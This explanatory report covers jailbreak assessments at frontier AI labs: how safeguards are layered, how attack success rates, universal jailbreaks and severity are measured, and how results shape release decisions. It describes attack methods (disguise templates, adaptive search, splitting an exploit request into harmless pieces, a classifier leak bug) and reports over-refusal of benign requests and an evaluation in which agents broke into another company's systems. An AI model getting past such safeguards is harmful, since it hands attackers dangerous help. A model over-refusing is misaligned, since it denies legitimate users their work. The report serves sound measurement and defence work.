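# Jailbreak assessments at frontier AI labs: what they measure and how they affect release decisions

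## What a jailbreak assessment is

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, train their models to refuse some requests and add further checks around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes these safeguards fail, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreak assessments measure how well the safeguards withstand jailbreak attempts, or how serious a particular failure is. Labs run these assessments before releasing a model, often with government institutes and outside researchers, and publish some of the results in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a new model.

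*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts a dispute over a jailbreak of Anthropic's widely used model Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, after reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. The company and the government disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was and had no common measure to settle the matter.

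### What counts as a jailbreak

Microsoft's threat intelligence team defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail (Kumari, *Explained*, November 2026). Under this definition, the harm depends on what the safeguards were meant to prevent. Someone who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has not yet broken into any computer. The potential harm grows with the model's abilities and with the tools and data it can reach.

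Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Definitions of "universal" vary. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. CNAS requires only that the same added text work across "many different requests", possibly in unrelated domains. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore needs to include the definition used.

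Few people in the field expect safeguards never to fail. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. It also reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak grew from minutes to several hours over successive models. So assessors spend most of their effort working out how hard a bypass is to find and what an attacker gains from it.

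In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the definition in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* covers only input that the user provides. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone else hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or other material that the model reads while working for the user.

### The safeguards a request meets

From here on, this report uses one invented request as its example. A user uploads the source code of a file-transfer program that many companies run and asks the model to find an unreported flaw in it and write code that exploits the flaw to take over a server.

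Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system); low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find; and benign uses, such as debugging. The file-transfer request is high-risk dual use because security professionals do such work under contract, but criminals also do it without permission.

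Access controls apply to the request first and determine who may use a given model or function. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners who do defensive security work.

If the account has access, classifiers come next. These separate AI systems screen inputs or outputs and block those that look dangerous. When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, the user receives a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

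A request that passes this check reaches the model, which is trained to decline certain kinds of help. These refusals can vary by user. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of how it prepared the model for release.

If the model starts to comply, classifiers that screen its reply can still interrupt it. OpenAI is also developing activation classifiers. According to Kumari, these monitor the model's internal signals while it produces an answer and can stop it from using external tools.

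The remaining safeguards work after the conversation. Labs search past use for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and train new classifiers against techniques that got past the existing safeguards. Searching past use might reveal a user who passed every earlier check by obtaining the exploit in ten harmless-looking pieces.

Anthropic acknowledges that no single layer is a perfect defence and relies on several layers combined, an approach known as defence in depth. Readers of a test result therefore need to know which layers were running when the tester attacked.

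### Three assessments under one name

People use "jailbreak assessment" for three activities that answer different questions, and the file-transfer request would fare differently in each.

One kind of jailbreak assessment scores a model's resistance to attack. Testers add the request to a collection of harmful requests, wrap each one in jailbreak techniques, and have a grader record how often the model gives real help. For the file-transfer request, the grader would check whether the reply contained a working exploit. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the result to better training of the model itself and does not state whether the classifiers around it were running, so the 8.5% is not necessarily the share that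 would succeed against the public product.

Resistance scores also depend heavily on what the tester counts. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's test. The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted refusals of individual requests in its own test set, while FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques to search for a single attack that would get the model to answer most requests in a domain.

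A lab that is about to release a model has to judge whether its safeguards as a whole are sufficient. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards covers classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, threat intelligence and rapid response before a section on "overall sufficiency". Assessors judging overall sufficiency can accept that some prompt will one day extract the file-transfer exploit. They use a resistance score as one piece of evidence in deciding whether an attacker could do so often enough, and go unnoticed for long enough, to mount an attack the lab regards as severe.

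Rating a discovered jailbreak starts with a technique that somebody has already shown to work. If a researcher reports a prompt that makes the model write an exploit for a software flaw, the raters compare the output with what an attacker could have obtained anyway. If common scanners or weaker public models find the same flaw and write the same code, the capability gain is zero, and Anthropic's draft severity scale assigns the lowest rating without further scoring. The rating is higher if no other tool can do this and the prompt also works on other software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published the first version of a shared scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that a zero on this scale means ordinary procedures should deal with the jailbreak, not that it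 is harmless.

The same reply to the same request can therefore count as a failure in a resistance test, have no effect on a release decision and receive the lowest severity rating. News that someone has "jailbroken" a model doesn't establish the test result, the effect on release or the severity.

### From capability test to release

Each lab in the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the parts these policies share. The lab identifies a risk, sets a capability threshold for it, tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. The lab then runs jailbreak tests to check whether the added safeguards hold, before it decides to release, restrict or delay the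 model.

GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level is for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI scaled up the testing of its safeguards before it had reached a conclusion. On 1 September, based on further capability tests, it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. On a set of 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, Astra had far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

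Because of that finding, OpenAI required the safeguards to stop malicious users from obtaining such exploits and to contain the model if it took unauthorised action on its own. Jailbreak tests mainly assess the protection against malicious users. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, trained the model to refuse more reliably, and reran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked. It then restricted the release, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cyber work. When OpenAI announced that it considered the safeguards sufficient, a new wave of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) was still under way, by its own account.

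Labs may also change a model after testing it and before releasing it. In OpenAI's first tests, GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI adjusted the limits at which the model refuses, then released it in November 2026 with stricter default restrictions on cyber requests.

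### A capability test with the safeguards off

Reports on capability tests often read like reports of broken safeguards. In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had defeated Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted route for an intruder. The models received no hints and one objective, to recover the credential of an administrator account in the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for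 GPT-6 Astra.

The institute ran all of these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Testing this way makes sense because a model that refuses a task doesn't reveal whether it could have done it. But disabling the safeguards also removes everything that a jailbreak has to defeat, so a model would have earned the same score on Zero Energy whether its public version blocked every attack or none.

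In OpenAI's results for the three models, capability scores did not predict changes in jailbreak resistance. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also far harder to jailbreak. GPT-6.2 Astra was quicker and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, but it was easier to jailbreak in OpenAI's first tests.

The result is limited even as a measure of capability, because the network had automated defences but no security staff to respond, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI did show that much depends on the safeguards. Its findings support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at the Critical level, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports, but do not show whether the public versions could break into a real network. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу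 кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's reply that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cyber functions requires separate verification, which the Zero Energy runs can neither confirm nor refute.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the evaluation. The company therefore had to run separate tests afterwards to argue that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

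### Blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests

A lab could make any model almost immune to jailbreaks by having it refuse nearly everything. The main drawback of stricter safeguards is over-refusal, which means blocking harmless requests. Over-refusal is hard to avoid in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. The file-transfer request might come from a consultant the program's owner hired to test it, and she might word it exactly as a thief would.

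Anthropic deals with the ambiguity by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Infobae describes as less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks.

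A resistance score can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's benchmark *Fortress* therefore pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, which cover weapons, political violence and crime, with a harmless counterpart. Each model gets a risk score for the harmful help it gives and a separate score for the benign requests it refuses, so a model that refuses everything does well on the first and very badly on the second. *Path to Astra* gives no such refusal score alongside OpenAI's 91.5% for Astra, although the company warned that the safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intends.

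Labs can reduce the trade-off by treating users differently. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts and gives selected defenders wider access. Under such a scheme, the consultant could get her exploit while an anonymous account could not. But the lab then has to know who its users are, and a thief could use a consultant's stolen credentials to get the same access.

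The width of the safety margin also affects how many jailbreaks there are to find. Anthropic classes a bypass as minor when it unblocks only a request inside that margin, which the lab thought was probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. With a narrower margin, the model would have answered the request and nobody would have reported a jailbreak. A cautious lab can therefore receive more reports of bypasses than a permissive one, even though its model gives attackers less help.

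## Tests with fixed sets of attacks

The simplest tests of a model's resistance to jailbreaks use a fixed set of harmful requests and known attacks. Labs use them to compare a new model with its predecessor, and outside groups use them to compare labs. Since July 2026, these groups have published several rankings, which sometimes conflict.

### From a request to a rate

The tester first needs requests that any lab would want its model to refuse. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, built a set of plainly harmful questions, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons. *ClearHarm* explains that many earlier sets also contain requests that some labs allow, such as those for medical advice or for arguments in favour of extreme political opinions, so a model can follow its developer's rules and still fail the test. Attackers found it harder to get harmful answers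 on the new set than on StrongREJECT, an older set that OpenAI used in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5.

The requests should also not favour one model. For a 1,000-prompt test, since retired, Scale Labs had its red-teamers write over 90% of the prompts from scratch without targeting any particular model. A member of the safety team who had not seen any model's answers then chose which prompts to keep.

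Next, the tester combines each request with attack templates, ready-made texts that disguise the request or give it a pretext. The file-transfer request would appear once plainly and once in each template. Templates can change the result a great deal. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 comparison of ten commercial models on weapons questions, one type of attack succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 33.8% for direct requests.

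The tester sends each combination to the model and passes the reply to a grader, usually another AI model with written instructions on what counts as harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successful:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts × 100%

The measured success rate depends on whether the tester counts each disguised prompt or each underlying request. Franco (2026) tested Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study done at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In one part of the study, Franco put each request into six fixed disguises, which made 46,956 attempts per model. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful help in 80 of them, a rate of 0.17%. If the 80 successes came from 80 different requests, about 1% of the requests succeeded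 in at least one disguise. The rate per request matters more to an attacker who can try all six disguises.

### The chance of success over many attempts

A user whose first attempt fails can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It lists the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which for requests about chemical weapons is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. By the formula, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after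 about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

The results of a public contest suggest that real attempts are not independent. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to Gray Swan's test platform to try to break 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 messages each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 1,200 would almost certainly succeed at least once, yet only 1,179 people did. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages. But the people who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, which suggests that they found something that worked and reused it.

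The formula overstates the risk when a model reliably answers a few harmful requests and refuses the rest. Suppose a model always answers one of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 99. Its attack success rate is 1%, but someone who picks one of these requests at random and sends it 100 times still has a 1% chance of an answer. Franco found a milder version of this pattern in automated attacks on Claude Fable 5, where more than half of the successes came at the first step of the search and later steps added less and less. Skilled attackers may do better than the formula predicts because they learn from each refusal, but the lab may ban their accounts before the hundredth attempt.

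A tester who sees no successful attacks in n independent attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n.

The rule of three applies only to attacks like those in the sample. In Franco's study, a program reworded about 725 cyber requests once each to make them more persuasive, and Fable 5 gave no confirmed harmful help on any of them. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate of such attacks. When a program instead kept rewriting the same requests in response to the model's refusals, it succeeded four times, a rate of 0.6%.

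### Grader errors

When successes are rare, even a fairly good grader can get the rate badly wrong. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured success rate will be about 2.9%, and about two thirds of the reported successes will be errors.

To reduce such errors, Franco used one model to score the replies during the attack, then had five models from five different companies re-grade every reply the first had flagged. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged the reply harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged replies met this threshold, depending on the attack and the model under test. GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash judged only 20.0% harmful.

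The number of judges who must agree affects the ranking as well as the rates. The figures below combine adaptive search and one-time persuasive rewording, the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
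| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row. Opus 4.8 is the easiest to jailbreak if one judge is enough, and Fable 5.1 is the easiest if three or more must agree.

Graders also miss some successful attacks. In a small manual sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, roughly a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. A grader that reads only the opening would count these as refusals. The five judges in Franco's study read full replies, but they saw only those the first grader had flagged, so they could not catch successes it had missed. Franco therefore treats the success rates as lower bounds. Nobody has checked them against human judgement on a large scale.

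A more detailed marking scheme leaves less to the grader's judgment. For each prompt in Fortress, Scale AI wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply. For the file-transfer request, a grader using such questions might check whether the reply identifies a real flaw and whether the code would run.

### What OpenAI reports in its system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) separates ordinary refusal tests from jailbreak tests. The refusal tables give the share of replies that stay within OpenAI's policies in conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models handled badly, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on the earlier set. The error rates are therefore much higher than in normal use. To estimate error rates in normal use, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in a sample of past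 ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

The jailbreak test uses attacks from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. Each attack runs over several messages and can adapt to the model's replies, so only the scenarios and general strategies are fixed. The grader scores each reply by whether it meaningfully helps someone do harm. OpenAI then charts how often the model resists in the worst case, for attackers with smaller and larger budgets.

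To pass a scenario with many attempts, the model has to withstand every attack and the grader has to judge every reply correctly. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, a model that withstands every attack would still appear to fail about 39% of scenarios with 100 attempts. OpenAI therefore expects results to vary more when there are many attempts, and calls its figures "directional rather than definitive". It found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant as GPT-5.5.

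These results are for the model without the full safeguards of the public product. OpenAI adds classifiers that, by its account, make the product much harder to jailbreak, but the jailbreak chart doesn't measure how much harder. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 article from FAR.AI, argues that most labs publish results only with safeguards or only without them, and that they should publish both.

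OpenAI's later announcements give single figures, such as the 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the November 2026 system card, where OpenAI says it adjusted the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after jailbreak resistance fell.

These figures are little use for comparing labs. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), labs have described their safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a model only with its predecessor. For example, Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the classifier it added to Fable 5 concerns one reported technique, while OpenAI's 91.5% covers a whole set of tests. In the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests, including jailbreak tests, on each other's public models, in what OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind.

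### Searching for universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes how FAR.AI compared four models in July 2026. The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them from published research, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the material instead of copying it, because labs tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested each model on a sample of 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together.

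Timm and colleagues ran the attacks on harmful requests in the chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber domains. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it passed FAR.AI's 75% cut-off in at least one of these five domains. They also estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
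|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The totals are 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the cyber domain alone, the expected cost of finding a technique that makes Grok 4.5 answer most requests of the same kind as the file-transfer request falls to $24.

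Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But Timm and colleagues found that both kinds of attack tended to succeed most often in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random attacks can therefore show a lab where its safeguards are weakest, even if they understate how often expert-guided attacks would succeed.

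By the rule of three, no success in 1,000 random combinations means that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal jailbreaks. With 100 million combinations, and if the sample was representative, the number that work could be anywhere from zero to about 300,000. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one at random. It is an estimate of search effort with FAR.AI's own tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns against reading it as a market price.

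Because of the 75% cut-off, an attack that works on 60% of cyber requests does not count as universal, although many attackers would be satisfied with it. A model can therefore have no universal jailbreaks and still answer a fair number of harmful requests.

Timm and colleagues combined the test with a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have safeguards that prevent any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other labs have described publicly and already use, so failing it is strong evidence that a lab has left out available protection.

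Passing is weaker evidence, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that a program improves by trial and error against the model. In Franco's study, such attacks accounted for 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5, the model on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are powerful, but left them out of the first version because such methods are often more complex and expensive. They plan to include them in later versions.

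### Scores for dozens of models

Gray Swan's tracker covers 54 models, many more than FAR.AI's leaderboard, but reports a simpler measure, the chance that a single attempt will draw out help with chemical or biological weapons. The attempts include both one-message attacks and longer conversations. Among the models added in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The rates are 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests and keeps the test items private so that labs don't train on them by accident.

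The per-attempt rate is only a starting point, since protection against chemical and biological misuse weakens under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan told reporters that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but it also does business with the industry it rates. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both Gray Swan and FAR.AI among the outside groups that test models before release. Despite the partnership, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL broke most often in the November contest, in 11.4% of attempts.

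Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that counts over-refusal, which Gray Swan's break rates do not. The company, which compares AI models, combined four public tests, including Fortress, with one of its own that adds common attack techniques. For each of 56 models, the index averages the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as political bias, where people disagree about the right answer.

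In early Fortress results from 2025, Scale AI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a risk score of 14 out of 100, the best among the models it highlighted, but the model also refused 21.8% of harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66 and refused only 1.4% of them. A ranking by risk alone would leave out this difference in refusals, which might lead a user who needs help with legitimate security work to prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

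The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from the industry consortium MLCommons describes a test in the AILuminate series that grades a model's safety on ordinary harmful requests, then repeats the measurement with publicly known jailbreaks. The difference between the two results is called the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse with the jailbreaks than without them.

A model with a small gap can still be less safe than one with a larger gap. If a model's safety score drops from 95 to 80 under attack, its gap is 15 points. A model that drops from 60 to 55 has a gap of only 5, but it is less safe both with and without jailbreaks. The gap helps a developer see whether attacks or ordinary requests cause most of the harm, but someone choosing between models needs the two underlying scores.

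### Why the rankings differ

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, while Franco confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8. These results are compatible because Franco counted individual answers rather than universal jailbreaks. Franco also covered ten categories, including insults, copyright and medical advice, and used adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI had left out. Both models did well against fixed attacks, the part where the two studies are most similar. In Franco's study, fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

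The subjects a test set covers can reverse the ranking of models. Requests to develop exploits, which include the file-transfer request, succeeded in 21.9% of Franco's attempts on Opus 4.8 and in none on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was by far the most vulnerable to requests for psychological manipulation, which succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 had the lowest overall success rate of the three but the highest on misinformation, at 21.7%. More cyber requests in the test set would make Opus 4.8 look worse, and more manipulation requests would make Fable 5.1 look worse.

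Rankings also depend on how testers count empty replies. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to almost 44% of Franco's attempts, and Opus 4.8 to 9%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so it lowers the attack success rate. Among attempts that got an answer, adaptive search succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Persuasive rewording still succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.1%). Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search therefore came mostly from answering less often. Empty replies still protect the public from harmful answers, but they may also mean that users with harmless requests get no answer.

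Results also differ because tests run with different safeguards in place. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may block a request before it reaches the model. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers without any safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but the ranking therefore compares protected services with models without classifiers. OpenAI's jailbreak test leaves out most of the safeguards even for a closed model, so its figures are likely to be worse than an outsider's results for the same model.

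Even tests with the same name can differ. AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes two versions of that benchmark. The original applies 16 attack methods to each harmful request, while the version on a Stanford leaderboard gives the model the 400 requests directly. The two versions also use different graders. A model could score well on the Stanford version and badly on the original, because only the original includes jailbreaks. The lab marks the Stanford version as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

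Finally, rankings compare particular versions of models. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, a security vendor, placed Grok 4.7 third, although FAR.AI had found Grok 4.5 the weakest of the four models it tested. Different test methods may explain this, or xAI may have improved the safeguards between versions. An update can improve safeguards in one area but not in others. Using expert-guided attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

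Newer versions of a model can also do worse. Franco first published the study in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Rewording a request once to make it more persuasive succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 and did not retest Fable 5 with attacks from that model. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its exact size.

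## Open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards

Fixed tests can favour newer models because the attacks in them may come from earlier work on older ones. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, for example, GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of high-risk biology prompts produced in the same way, and Astra refused 97.3%. To test whether Astra's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training. But fixed prompts can't show how a model handles a real attacker, who can read a refusal and try something else.

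Labs therefore also run open-ended tests, in which people or programs receive a goal and choose their own methods. A tester working on the file-transfer request would keep changing the approach until the model wrote a working exploit or time ran out.

Testers measure the hours of work, money or computing time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that works on nearly every request. A success rate is not very informative here, because a skilled tester may fail thousands of times before finding one. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it tries to ensure that finding one takes an attacker "considerable time and effort". FAR.AI's cost estimates express this effort in money, although its search did not adapt to the model's replies.

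### Anthropic's bounty studies

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested new safeguards by paying outsiders to attack them. The safeguards were classifiers that checked the model's inputs and outputs. They were trained on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

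Sharma and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks because they think a non-expert would need one to build a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person can't check the model's answers, so the answers have to be reliable. The work has many steps, so the jailbreak has to succeed on most of the questions that come up. The answers also have to be detailed enough to act on.

The team invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many it answered.

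No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as that model would give, no report contained more than six answers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but participants did extract some harmful information despite the classifiers.

The team estimated the study's red-teaming hours from usage logs and adjusted the estimate using what some participants reported about their own work. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The study is usually summarized as "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming, which is close to the bottom of that range.

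Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. They attributed the error to the system around the classifiers rather than the classifiers themselves. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker who used the error would have obtained the same information.

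The classifiers in the bounty also refused far more requests than later versions did. The study's reported increases of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on Claude.ai and 23.7% in computation come from a later set of classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that set with automated attacks, and the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested a different system from the one with the low rate of over-refusal.

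Anthropic repeated the exercise for a successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Participants attacked through an API, which lets programs send requests directly, and tried to get answers to eight target questions. The team first had models without safeguards answer the same questions. A participant's answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded answer.

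According to CNAS, participants made 198,000 attempts in more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. That is almost two attempts a minute, so they probably used programs to send many of them. Anthropic counted queries only from users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries, since others might have been using their access for something unrelated, which would have inflated the number of attacks.

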